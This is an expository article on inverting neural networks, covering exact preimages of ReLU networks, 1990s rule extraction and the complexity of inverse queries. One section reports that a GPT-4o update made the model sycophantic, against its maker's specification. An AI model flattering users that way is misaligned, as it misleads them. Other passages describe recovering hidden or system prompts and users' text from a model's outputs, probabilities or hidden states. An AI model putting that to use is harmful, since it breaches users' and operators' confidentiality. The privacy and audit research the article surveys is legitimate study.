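# The inverse problem for neural networks: recovering inputs and specifications from outputs

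## What it means to invert a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Engineers train the network by running it on examples and adjusting the weights until the outputs are right. Running a trained network forwards is easy. The network applies a long series of multiplications and additions to its input, such as an image or a passage of text, to produce a set of scores. A network that recognizes digits produces a score for each digit from 0 to 9, and a language model produces one for each word that might come next. The inverse problem is to start from the output and infer something about the input, or about the rule that connects the two.

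Researchers have worked on inverting neural networks since at least the 1990s, for several reasons. An engineer may want to know every situation in which a network would issue a dangerous command. Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, also wanted to recover the rule that a trained network computes. Privacy researchers worry that a company that sends or stores a network's internal numbers, believing them unreadable, may be exposing its customers' text.

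### Layers and ReLU

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next layer. In its simplest form a layer computes

ℓ(x) = α(Wx + b)

where x is the incoming list, W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and α is an activation function, which acts on each number separately. Each number in the result is the output of one neuron. The part inside the brackets only multiplies and adds, and mathematicians call such a map affine. A network N with k layers is the composition N = ℓₖ ∘ … ∘ ℓ₁: apply ℓ₁ to the input, apply ℓ₂ to the result, and so on. Without activation functions the whole chain would collapse into one affine map, however many layers it had.

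The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a very common activation function that outputs max(x, 0). A ReLU neuron is on when its output is positive and off when its output is zero. An input's activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on for that input. A ReLU network applies the same affine map to all inputs that share an activation pattern, so the function it computes is made of flat pieces.

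### Image, preimage and injectivity

The image of a set of inputs under a function is the set of outputs they produce. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the function maps into it. For ReLU, the preimage of 3 is the single point 3, the preimage of 0 is the half-line of non-positive numbers, and the preimage of −1 is empty because ReLU never outputs a negative number. Applying ReLU and then taking the preimage of the result can therefore lose information. For example, ReLU maps −5 to 0, and the preimage of 0 contains every other non-positive number as well as −5.

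A function is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. ReLU is not injective because it sends all negative numbers to zero. A variant called the leaky ReLU fixes this by multiplying negative numbers by a small positive constant, such as 0.01. But an input of −1 then gives −0.01, so an error of 0.01 in reading the output becomes an error of 1 in the recovered input. Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* that injective activations of this kind give the inverse problem a unique but unstable solution.

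A layer of ReLU neurons can be injective even though ReLU is not. Take a single input x and two neurons, one computing ReLU(x) and the other ReLU(−x). Then x = −5 gives (0, 5), x = 5 gives (5, 0), and no two values of x give the same output. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that a ReLU layer needs at least twice as many neurons as inputs to be injective everywhere, but whether a layer with that many neurons is injective depends on its weights.

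How much can be recovered also depends on the particular input. Each neuron that is on gives an exact equation about the input, whereas a neuron that is off gives only an inequality (the number inside the brackets was zero or less). Behrmann and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and examined its first layer of 3,500 neurons. When 784 or more of them were on, they treated the equations as determining the image completely. When fewer than 723 were on, the preimage was infinite, and in between they found both finite and infinite preimages. Another network had only 100 neurons in its first layer, which give at most 100 equations, too few to determine 784 pixels. They altered an image of a 3 into what looks like a 6, and into what looks like a 4, without changing any of that layer's 100 outputs.

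### Four tasks that share a name

Researchers use the word "inversion" for at least four different tasks, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating a success at one as a success at another. A network small enough to work out by hand, from *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (2019), separates them. It takes two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and computes

G(z) = ReLU( ReLU(z₁ + 2z₂) − ReLU(3z₁ + z₂) ).

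Suppose the output is 1.

The easiest task is to find some input with a desired output. The input (1, 3) works because the inner neurons give 7 and 6, and the difference is 1. For large networks, the usual method is to start from a guess and adjust it until the output is right. Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Neural Networks*, did this with networks that classify MNIST digits. They picked a digit, started with a random image and ran a root-finding algorithm on the pixels until the network gave that digit a probability of at least 0.9 and every other digit at most 0.1. The method worked even on a network with 99.8% validation accuracy. The resulting images look like random noise.

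A harder task is to describe the preimage, the set of all inputs that produce the desired output. For G and the output 1, the preimage consists of two half-lines that start at (−0.2, 0.6). One passes through (−1, 1) and (−3, 2), the other through (0, 1) and (1, 3). In the slides for their paper, Forets and Schilling reserve "actual preimage" for a complete answer like this, and use "pseudo preimage" for methods that produce one high-scoring image or highlight the pixels that mattered. If the network is a ReLU network and the set of outputs is a polyhedron (a region defined by finitely many linear inequalities), the preimage is always a finite union of polyhedra, and a program can compute it exactly by working backwards, layer by layer.

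Someone who has observed an output may instead want to recover the input that produced it. Suppose that a user typed in (−1, 1). The inner neurons give 1 and 0, so the output is 1. An observer who searches for an input that gives 1 may well find (1, 3), and cannot tell that it is the wrong one because it also produces 1. On a larger scale, the noise images of Pattichis and colleagues match the score for a 7 without resembling any 7 that a person wrote. More searching would not help the observer, since the output alone does not contain enough information to identify the original input.

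Outside knowledge can narrow down the possible inputs. If the observer knows that both numbers lie between −1 and 1, then z₁ must lie between −1 and 0, and z₂ between 0.6 and 1. If they must also be whole numbers, only (−1, 1) and (0, 1) remain. The inputs to language models are similarly restricted, because they are sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed list. A map that sends many different lists of real numbers to the same output may still send every sequence of tokens to a different output.

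The remaining task is to recover a specification, a statement of what a system does or should do. It could be a rule from inputs to outputs, an objective or an instruction. The evidence is usually a set of inputs paired with their outputs. An observer who sends 1, 2 and 3 to a ReLU neuron and gets the same numbers back might reasonably conclude that it copies its input, and only a negative input would show that it doesn't.

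### What a network does and what it was meant to do

The word "specification" can mean a description of behaviour or a statement of intent, and the two often differ. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish three levels. The ideal specification is what the designers want, the design specification is the objective they build in, and the revealed specification is what the system actually does.

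One example is a tool that Amazon developed to rate job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. The company presumably wanted high ratings for strong candidates, but its engineers built in an objective that favoured résumés similar to those of people Amazon had already hired. The tool then gave lower ratings to résumés with words such as "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". A perfect inversion of this tool would usefully have recovered the penalty on "women's", but not the wish for strong candidates, because nothing in the tool's behaviour reflected that wish.

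Some developers publish the specifications they intend their language models to follow, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, so anyone can compare them with the models' behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of models against their makers' own documents, cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to the company's specification. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, report that GPT-4o, by now an old model, failed 70.7% of the mandatory rules that applied to it in the Model Spec, while two Claude models failed 0.0% and 9.1% of theirs. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the answers were judged by another language model, itself a Claude. When the researchers used judges from two other companies, one model's overall compliance score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the ranking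 of the models stayed the same. Even so, a rule inferred from GPT-4o's behaviour would clearly not have been the rule that OpenAI wrote down.

### What an observer has to work with

White-box access means having the network's weights. Black-box access means being able only to send inputs and see outputs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add a middle level, grey-box access, for outsiders who see some internal quantities but do not have full access to the model. What an observer can see of a single run varies a great deal:

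| Observation | What it contains | Lowest level of access that usually provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The top-scoring class, such as "7" | Black-box |
| Text | The words that a language model produces | Black-box |
| Probabilities | A probability for each class or each possible next token | Grey-box |
| Logits | The raw scores from which the network computes the probabilities | Grey-box |
| Hidden states | The vector of numbers that a language model computes at a given layer for each token | Grey-box |

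Converting logits to a label loses information. Suppose a classifier with three classes computes the logits (2, 1, 0). Softmax, the standard conversion, turns them into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The logits (7, 6, 5) give exactly the same probabilities, so the probabilities determine the logits only up to a constant added to all of them. The label shows only which score was highest. Services differ in how much of this information they expose, which affects how much of the input can be recovered. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025) recovered hidden prompts from next-token probabilities and concluded that these probabilities leak considerably more information than previously known.

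Access to a model's weights is separate from access to the internals of a particular run. Some companies, including DeepSeek and the maker of Qwen, publish a model's weights and also offer the model as a web service. An outsider can study the model but still sees only text when the service answers someone's question. In other systems, a client's device runs the model's early layers and sends the resulting hidden states, but not the text, to a server that runs the rest. If the server's operator also has the weights, this setting gives inversion the most information to work with.

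The number of outputs an attacker can observe also matters. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) contrasts recovering a user's hidden prompt from a single output with recovering a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. An attacker trying to recover a system prompt can send new questions and collect as many answers as the service allows.

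### Does the output determine the answer, and can anyone compute it?

These are the two questions to put to any case of inversion, and a favourable reply to one implies nothing about the other.

Whether the output determines the answer depends on the task. If the task is to find just one input with a given output, it doesn't matter how many others there are. The preimage is always determined, since the network and the set of outputs define it. The actual input can be recovered exactly only if the preimage contains a single admissible point, and approximately only if its admissible points are close together. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, formalizes the approximate version by asking whether all admissible inputs with outputs in a given region lie within a distance δ of each other. For G with the output 1 and no limits on the input, the answer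 is no for every δ, because the half-lines are infinitely long. A specification is the least determined of all when the evidence is a finite number of tests, as the example of the ReLU neuron showed.

Even when only one input could have produced an output, finding that input can be hard. Nikolaou and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under mild conditions, different prompts never give a language model the same hidden states. But GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, far too many to try one by one. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) say the practical question is how efficiently inversion can be done. They recover most ten-token prompts on a single graphics card without trying them all.

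Computer scientists classify the difficulty of such problems by treating them as yes-or-no questions. A question is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in co-NP if every "no" answer does. For ReLU networks, "Does any input in this range produce an unsafe output?" is in NP because one unsafe input proves the answer is "yes". The same input would prove that the answer to "Are all inputs in this range safe?" is "no", so that question is in co-NP. Finding a proof can be much harder than checking one, and no known method is fast in every case for the hardest problems in either class. Wurm proved that the question about the distance δ is among the hardest in co-NP. Such results concern the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to invert.

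## Two small networks inverted exactly

Forets and Schilling computed complete preimages for two ReLU networks so small that they could print every weight. One sorts points in a square into two classes, and the other approximates a parabola. Each has two hidden layers (the layers between the input and the final layer) of two or three neurons. Their method dates from the 1990s and in principle works for any ReLU network, but the computation it needs grows very quickly with the number of neurons.

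### Undoing one layer

The algorithm works from the last layer back to the first, and in each layer it undoes the activation function before the affine map. The starting set of outputs must be a polyhedron or a finite union of polyhedra. For a union, the algorithm treats each polyhedron separately and collects the results.

The affine step is the easier of the two. Write the polyhedron as Cy ≤ d, where each row of the table C, together with the matching entry of the list d, gives one inequality. An input x belongs to the preimage exactly when Wx + b satisfies all the inequalities:

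C(Wx + b) ≤ d, which rearranges to CWx ≤ d − Cb.

The result is another polyhedron with the same number of inequalities. This step does not require W to be invertible, so it works even when the affine map sends many inputs to one output.

In Forets and Schilling's example, the map is f(x) = −0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ + 2 and the outputs of interest lie between 2 and 3. As inequalities, these are y ≤ 3 and −y ≤ −2. Substituting f(x) for y and moving the constant 2 to the other side gives

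0 ≤ −0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ ≤ 1.

This is the band between two parallel lines in the plane. It is infinitely long because a single output number constrains only one combination of x₁ and x₂.

Now suppose that x₁ and x₂ are the outputs of two ReLU neurons that receive the numbers v₁ and v₂. To find which values of v₁ and v₂ lead into the band, the algorithm splits the (v₁, v₂) plane into four pieces, one per activation pattern. Where a neuron is on, ReLU is injective and returns its input unchanged, so an inequality on the neuron's output also applies to its input. Where a neuron is off, ReLU is constant, so the algorithm only needs to check whether 0 is an acceptable output.

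| v₁ | v₂ | ReLU outputs | Part of the preimage |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | (v₁, v₂) | The part of the band where v₁ > 0 |
| zero or less | positive | (0, v₂) | All points with v₁ ≤ 0 and 0 < v₂ ≤ 3.125 |
| positive | zero or less | (v₁, 0) | Empty |
| zero or less | zero or less | (0, 0) | All points with v₁ ≤ 0 and v₂ ≤ 0 |

The 3.125 comes from 0.32v₂ ≤ 1. The third row is empty because −0.46v₁ is negative whenever v₁ is positive, and the band requires a value of at least 0. In the last row both neurons are off, so it is enough to check the point (0, 0). That point lies in the band, so the whole piece, a quarter of the plane, belongs to the preimage. The complete preimage is the union of the three non-empty pieces.

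### A classifier with two inputs

The first of the two networks takes a point in the unit square and returns two scores, y₁ and y₂. It has three layers:

h = ReLU(0.30x₁ + 0.53x₂ + 0.43, 0.77x₁ + 0.42x₂ − 0.42)

g = ReLU(0.17h₁ − 0.07h₂ − 0.01, 0.71h₁ − 0.06h₂ + 0.49)

y = (0.35g₁ + 0.17g₂ + 0.03, −0.04g₁ + 0.08g₂ + 0.17)

Forets and Schilling looked for all inputs that the network puts in class 2, those with y₁ ≤ y₂. The last layer has no ReLU, so undoing it takes only the affine step, which turns y₁ ≤ y₂ into 0.39g₁ + 0.09g₂ ≤ 0.14. Undoing the ReLU in the second layer then gives four pieces. The next affine step expresses these pieces in terms of h₁ and h₂, and one of them contains only points where h₁ is negative. A ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number, so the algorithm drops that piece when it undoes the first layer's ReLU. The other three split again, and a last affine step gives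 conditions on x₁ and x₂.

Inside the unit square, the preimage is the region on or below a bent line that runs from about (0, 0.63) through (0.29, 0.47) to (1, 0.29). The line bends where the second neuron of the first layer switches on. Forets and Schilling also ran 300 random points through the network and coloured them by class. The points show roughly where the boundary runs, but only the preimage rules out a small region of the other class between the points.

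### How the pieces multiply

If an activation function has b affine pieces, a layer of n neurons has bⁿ possible combinations of them. Each piece of the preimage that remains after one layer can split into bⁿ pieces at the next, so k layers can produce b^(kn) pieces. For ReLU, b is 2. *When to Trust AI* (2023), a survey of methods for certifying networks, gives an example in which four pieces become 16. The classifier above also has 2⁴ = 16 possible activation patterns, but direct calculation from its weights shows that only 8 can occur. All 8 contribute a piece to the preimage of class 2. For two hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons each, the formula gives 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion pieces.

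Computing images forwards has the same worst case. Forets and Schilling report that in practice the number of pieces often grows moderately going forwards but much faster going backwards, probably because the backward sets soon become unbounded. Their classifier fits this explanation. Three of its four ReLU neurons are on at every point of the unit square, so a forward computation from the square involves only two activation patterns. The backward computation starts from a half-plane, with no limits on the input, and involves all eight.

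One of the two ways they tried to save work was to follow a single piece at each ReLU step and ignore the others. This gives an under-approximation, a set contained in the true preimage. If the chosen piece is empty, the algorithm has to go back and try another. In experiments on networks with many neurons per layer, most pieces were empty.

The other approach replaces exact shapes with boxes, which record only a lower and an upper bound for each coordinate. Boxes are useless for an unbounded preimage, so the classifier's ReLUs were replaced with leaky ReLUs, which are injective. Using boxes to undo the activations made the calculation about 100 times faster, but the over-approximation, a set that contains the true preimage, was visibly coarser. Much of the later work on larger networks involves finding tighter bounds of these two kinds.

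### A network trained on a parabola

The second network has one input, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. Forets and Schilling trained it on 100 samples of f(x) = x²/20, with x between −20 and 20. They divided the output range from 0 to 20 into 20 equal intervals and computed the preimage of each. They acknowledge that running the network forwards on many points between −20 and 20 would have given much the same result.

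They then asked which inputs give an output between 100 and 105, far above anything in the training data. For the parabola itself, the answer is the intervals from −45.83 to −44.72 and from 44.72 to 45.83. For the network, it is the intervals from −80.88 to −77.35 and from 68.46 to 71.48. The network keeps the parabola's general shape, with one branch on each side, but it reaches 100 much farther from zero than the parabola does, and its branches are not symmetric.

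The published weights explain why. All of the network's bends lie between about −10.7 and 13.2, and outside that range it is a straight line on each side, with a slope of about −1.4 on the left and 1.7 on the right. The parabola keeps getting steeper, and its slope is about 4.5 where its output is 100. At x = 45 the parabola gives about 101 and the network only about 61.

Sampling the training range would have missed this, because no input between −20 and 20 produces an output anywhere near 100. Sampling outside that range would have required guessing where to look, and the obvious guess, near ±45, would have found nothing. Computing the preimage requires no guess, and it shows that there are only two intervals, which no amount of sampling could establish. A network with six hidden neurons predictably extrapolates badly to inputs more than three times as large as any in its training data.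 The more useful lesson is that one can choose an output, even one that the training data never reached, and find every input that produces it.

The same calculation can prove that a network never produces certain outputs. Forets and Schilling computed the preimage of all outputs less than or equal to 0 and found it empty, so the network's output is always positive. For this network, a reader can check the result by hand. The last layer multiplies three ReLU outputs, which cannot be negative, by positive weights and adds 0.33, so the output is always at least 0.33. The proof also reveals a small error inside the training range, because the parabola equals 0 at x = 0, while the network outputs exactly 0.33 for every x between about −4.4 and 4.8. When the last layer has both positive and negative weights, there is usually no such shortcut, and the backward computation is more useful.

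### Thrun's intervals and Maire's polyhedra

In the 1990s, the usual activation function was the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. Researchers wanted to turn trained networks into readable if-then rules, and some saw that this required working backwards from the output.

Thrun (1994), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, assigned every neuron an interval that its value must stay inside. If nothing is known about a neuron, its interval is [0, 1]. A forward pass computes the smallest and largest values each neuron can take, given the intervals in the layer before it, and tightens its interval to match. A backward pass does the same using the layer after it. Thrun found each bound by linear programming, a standard technique for maximizing or minimizing a quantity subject to linear inequalities. The sigmoid always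 increases, so its inverse only needs to be applied to the two ends of an interval. Repeating the passes can only shrink the intervals. If they become inconsistent, no input satisfies all the requirements.

To prove a rule stating that every input in some box belongs to a class, Thrun assumed that the output falls outside the class and looked for a contradiction. The main test was a network that modelled a robot arm mounted on a table. The rules had to separate safe joint angles from those that would drive the arm into the table. One rule stated that the arm is safe whenever the second joint is at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°, regardless of the other joint angles, and it covered 17.1% of all configurations. Most rules covered far less. On average, the first 10 rules covered 30.2% of the space and the first 10,000 covered 84.4%. Rules near the boundary between safe and unsafe became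 very specific, because a finite number of boxes cannot completely fill a region with a curved edge.

Forets and Schilling repeated another of Thrun's experiments, on a sigmoid network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Thrun had trained it to approximate XOR (exclusive or), so its output should be close to 1 when exactly one input is close to 1. When x₁ is between 0 and 0.2 and x₂ is between 0.8 and 1, a single forward pass with intervals proves that the output lies between 0.51 and 0.79. The backward pass helps when the output is also restricted. If x₁ is between 0.8 and 1 and the output is at least 0.5, then x₂ is at most 0.41 and the output at most 0.86. A forward pass alone gives an upper bound of only 0.94 for the output and doesn't narrow x₂. (The paper prints a different range for x₁ here, which must be a misprint because it would contradict the first result, while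 the range from 0.8 to 1 agrees with the published weights.) They also proved that the output is below 0.5 whenever both inputs are at most 0.2, because assuming an output of at least 0.5 makes the intervals empty after one round.

This method never proves anything false, but it can miss things that are true. Thrun noted that linear programming analyses each layer of weights separately, which leaves the intervals wider than necessary. Separate intervals also cannot express a relation between two neurons. The diagonal band from the earlier example would become the whole plane, because x₁ and x₂ can each take any value within the band.

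Polyhedra can express such relations. Maire (1999), in *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra*, described rule extraction as an inversion problem and solved it by passing unions of polyhedra backwards through the network. The sigmoid is curved, so Maire replaced it with a chain of straight segments and divided the segments until the error was small enough. The extracted rules can therefore match the network as closely as desired. Melnik and Pollack (1999) published an algorithm for networks of threshold neurons, which switch abruptly between two values. Their algorithm also described the inputs behind each output as regions with flat sides.

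According to Forets and Schilling, earlier methods such as Maire's assumed that inputs or activations were bounded, or that the activation function could produce every real number. ReLU networks usually satisfy neither assumption, since a ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit and is never negative. Maire's method therefore may not apply to them, even though ReLU is already made of straight segments.

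Forets and Schilling repair Maire's procedure on the pieces where ReLU is constant. The procedure takes the outputs that a piece can produce, intersects them with the target set and inverts the result. When all n neurons are off, the only possible output is a single point, which takes at least n + 1 inequalities to describe. The correct preimage takes only n, one per neuron, so the procedure carries superfluous inequalities into every later step. Forets and Schilling instead check whether the point lies in the target set, then keep the whole piece if it does and discard it if it doesn't. They describe this as filling "a small technical gap" and say their main aim was to bring a neglected result to wider attention. Several research groups had recently begun to approximate preimages for networks that control machines, apparently without knowing of the work from the 1990s.

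### How large a network can exact methods handle?

The answer depends on the number of inputs as well as the number of neurons.

Nancy, Maillet and Barbier (2022), in *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, kept the output as a symbol. This makes the task much harder, but one calculation then yields a formula for the preimage of every possible output. The number of solution sets doubles with each added neuron, and the classical method they use to solve the inequalities is extremely slow. They conclude that the full calculation is impractical for large networks, but note that many applications need only a few of the solutions.

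Matoba and Fleuret (2020), in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, applied the same two backward steps to a network that takes the position of an approaching aircraft and outputs one of five advisories, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". Earlier researchers had divided the possible positions into small cells and checked each one. A cell that straddles the boundary between two advisories has to count as both, and even with 200 divisions along each of three dimensions, or 8 million cells, about 1% of the cells straddle a boundary. The resulting error can compound when an encounter is followed over many time steps, but exact preimages of the five advisories avoid it. However, the network that Matoba and Fleuret inverted for their published plot had only 16 neurons, and they fixed the angle of approach, which left two inputs.

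An algorithm can handle larger networks if it avoids activation patterns that never occur. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) does this by exploring the input space region by region instead of working through the network layer by layer. The algorithm starts at a random point and finds the polyhedron of inputs that share its activation pattern, then uses linear programming to identify the polyhedron's faces. Crossing a face switches certain neurons on or off, which gives the neighbouring polyhedron's activation pattern, and the algorithm moves from neighbour to neighbour until it has covered the whole space. Within each polyhedron the network is a single affine map, so finding the part of the preimage there takes one affine step.

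This approach is practical because the activations of different neurons are not independent. A network with N neurons has 2ᴺ possible activation patterns, but Vincent and Schwager note that the number that occur is closer to Nᵐ, where m is the number of inputs. For one of their examples, with 2 inputs and 20 neurons, 2ᴺ is about a million and Nᵐ is 400, and they found 166 regions. A network with few inputs can therefore have hundreds of neurons and still be manageable. For a network that takes a 784-pixel image, m is 784, so the formula gives little assurance that the number of patterns will be manageable.

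They also tested networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 5 inputs and 300 neurons. They checked whether a network ever outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Two networks did, and their algorithm found an unsafe region in 0.01 seconds because it could stop at the first one. The fastest exact layer-by-layer method took 6.66 and 5.45 seconds because it must finish the whole computation before it produces a result. Two other networks never gave the unsafe output, and for these the layer-by-layer method was roughly twice as fast, taking 9.35 and 17.28 seconds against 19.72 and 31.92.

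Injectivity can save further work. Vincent and Schwager trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons to predict the next state of an oscillator. The network turned out to be a homeomorphism, a continuous map with a continuous inverse, although the training had not required this. The preimage of a connected set is then also connected, so the algorithm can start inside the preimage and doesn't need to search for separate pieces. They chained ten copies of the network to trace states back through ten time steps, which gave 33,946 regions. The algorithm visited only 2,735 of them and finished in 1 minute instead of 16.

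Their largest example combined several trained networks into a single ReLU network that models an aircraft steering along a runway by camera. Its only inputs are the aircraft's sideways position and heading. It has 93,298 regions, and listing them took 44 hours on a desktop computer. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that computing an exact preimage is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. Better algorithms will therefore not remove the difficulty in general.

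## A logic puzzle written as a network: how hard inverse questions can be

An exact preimage can have exponentially many pieces, but this alone does not prove that inversion is hard, because an algorithm might avoid listing them. To show that no algorithm is fast on every network, computer scientists build networks whose inversion would solve a problem they already believe to be hard. Wurm does this with 3-SAT, a kind of logic puzzle. Variants of one small network then establish how hard several inverse queries are. These queries are questions about the inputs that produce outputs with a given property.

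### The puzzle and its network

A 3-SAT puzzle has variables that can be true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. A solution is an assignment of true and false that makes every clause true. This puzzle has three variables and two clauses:

(A or not B or C) and (A or not B or not C)

Setting A and B to true and C to false solves the puzzle. Setting A to false and B and C to true fails because it makes every literal in the second clause false.

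There are only eight assignments to try here, and six of them work. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means it is in NP and a computer can rewrite any other problem in NP as a 3-SAT puzzle in polynomial time, a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would therefore lead to one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

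Wurm's network takes one number per variable, here a, b and c, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has 17 neurons beyond the inputs. Twelve of them form the first hidden layer, two for each of the six possible literals. For the variable A they compute

value of A = 2 ReLU(a − ½) − 2 ReLU(a − 1)

value of not A = 2 ReLU(½ − a) − 2 ReLU(−a)

The value of A is 0 until a reaches ½, then rises to 1 at a = 1 and stays there. The value of not A is 1 until a reaches 0, then falls to 0 at a = ½ and stays there.

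The second hidden layer has four neurons, two per clause. If s is the sum of the values of a clause's three literals, the clause's value is ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which is s capped at 1. A clause with two true literals therefore counts only once. The last neuron adds up the clause values.

| Quantity | Input (1, 1, 0) | Input (0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Values of A, not B, C, not C | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
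| First clause: sum and capped value | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Second clause: sum and capped value | 2 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Output | 2 | 1 |

When every input is 0 or 1, the output is the number of true clauses, so finding such an input with output 2 solves the puzzle. Translating a puzzle with n variables and m clauses into a network takes only 4n + 2m + 1 neurons, which is 1,201 for 100 variables and 400 clauses.

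### Why fractions do not help

The network accepts any real numbers, so an input with output 2 might not correspond to an assignment. This would be a problem in a simpler network where the value of A was a and the value of not A was 1 − a. The input (½, ½, ½) would give every literal the value ½ and every clause a sum of 1.5, capped at 1. All clauses would then count as true in every puzzle, including puzzles that have no solution.

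In Wurm's network, an input of ½ makes both the variable and its negation 0, so (½, ½, ½) gives an output of 0. For any other input, rounding each number to 1 if it is greater than ½, and to 0 otherwise, never lowers the output. Suppose a clause is false for the rounded input. If it contains A, then a was at most ½, so the value of A was already 0 before rounding. If it contains not B, then b was greater than ½, so the value of not B was already 0 too. The whole clause therefore contributed 0 before rounding. Every other clause contributes 1 after rounding, and it contributed at most 1 before.

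For example, the input (3, 7, 0.2) gives an output of 2 and rounds to (1, 1, 0), which solves the puzzle. Anyone who can find an input with output 2 can therefore find a solution, even if the input contains fractions.

If a puzzle has no solution, no input produces the target output. There are eight ways to write a clause with A, B and C, each negated or not. A puzzle that contains all eight has no solution, because every assignment makes exactly one of them false. Its network has 29 neurons and never outputs more than 7, so the preimage of 8 is empty.

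### Classes for other questions

Within one activation pattern, a ReLU network is a set of linear equations and inequalities. Wurm combines this with a 1985 theorem by the mathematician Eduardo Sontag, which limits how hard a question about linear conditions can be, based on how many times it switches between "there is" and "for every". Questions that use only "there is" are in NP, and those that use only "for every" are in co-NP. A question of the form "is there a P such that, for every x, …" is in Σ₂ᵖ (pronounced "sigma-two-p"). This class contains both NP and co-NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger than either.

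Counting questions, which ask how many solutions a problem has, belong to the class #P ("sharp P") if a computer can check any proposed solution quickly.

| Question about a ReLU network | Form | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Does any input produce this output? | There is an input … | NP-complete |
| Is this layer injective? | For every pair of inputs … | co-NP-complete |
| Are all inputs behind this output close together? | For every pair of inputs … | co-NP-complete |
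| How many inputs produce this output? | How many inputs … | #P-complete |
| Does some trigger force this output? | There is a trigger such that, for every input … | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

### Reaching an output

The 3-SAT network shows that it is NP-hard to tell whether any input produces a given output. The usual argument that the question is also in NP uses the input as the short proof of a "yes" answer. Katz and colleagues relied on this argument in the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex. But an input is a list of real numbers, and Sälzer and Lange pointed out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) that the argument didn't rule out numbers with too many digits to read in polynomial time. They used the activation pattern as the proof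 instead. Once a computer knows which neurons are on, it can use linear programming to look for a suitable input in polynomial time. It also follows that if any input works, one with reasonably few digits does.

They found a mistake in the hardness half of the 2017 proof as well. Katz and colleagues had added a filter to each input x that was supposed to accept only numbers close to 0 or 1. In fact it accepted every number between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

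ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

which equals 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1. With these repairs, the problem is indeed NP-complete.

Inverse questions can be hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange proved this for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and separately for deeper networks whose weights take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that checking whether the output of a network with one hidden layer ever exceeds a threshold is hard even if the inputs are restricted to a tiny ball.

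The same holds for generators, networks that turn a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into something larger such as an image. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any latent code produces an observed output, even for a network with four layers and two outputs. To exclude fractions, the network in the proof clips each input to the range from −1 to 1, and one output adds up the absolute values. With n variables, this output equals n only if every clipped input is exactly −1 or 1. The other output counts the false clauses and has to be 0.

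*On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (2023) strengthens this result by showing that exact inversion takes time exponential in the length of the latent code, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. Roughly, the hypothesis is that when clauses can be any length, no method for solving logic puzzles of this kind is much faster than trying every assignment.

### Is a near miss easier?

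An attacker reconstructing a photograph does not need every pixel to be exactly right. Li, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved in *MixCon* that even approximate inversion, which means finding an input that gives nearly the right output, is hard for two-layer ReLU networks.

Their proof relies on the fact that it is NP-hard even to distinguish puzzles that have a solution from puzzles in which every assignment makes almost an eighth of the clauses false. The network has one output per clause, which should be 0, and many copies of the absolute value of each input, which should all be 1. An input whose output is close enough to this target must consist mostly of numbers near −1 or 1, and it can violate only a few clauses. Rounding it gives an assignment that makes a smaller share of the clauses false than the second kind of puzzle allows, so the puzzle must have a solution. A polynomial-time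 method for approximate inversion would therefore imply RP = NP, meaning that randomized algorithms could solve every problem in NP quickly, which few computer scientists believe.

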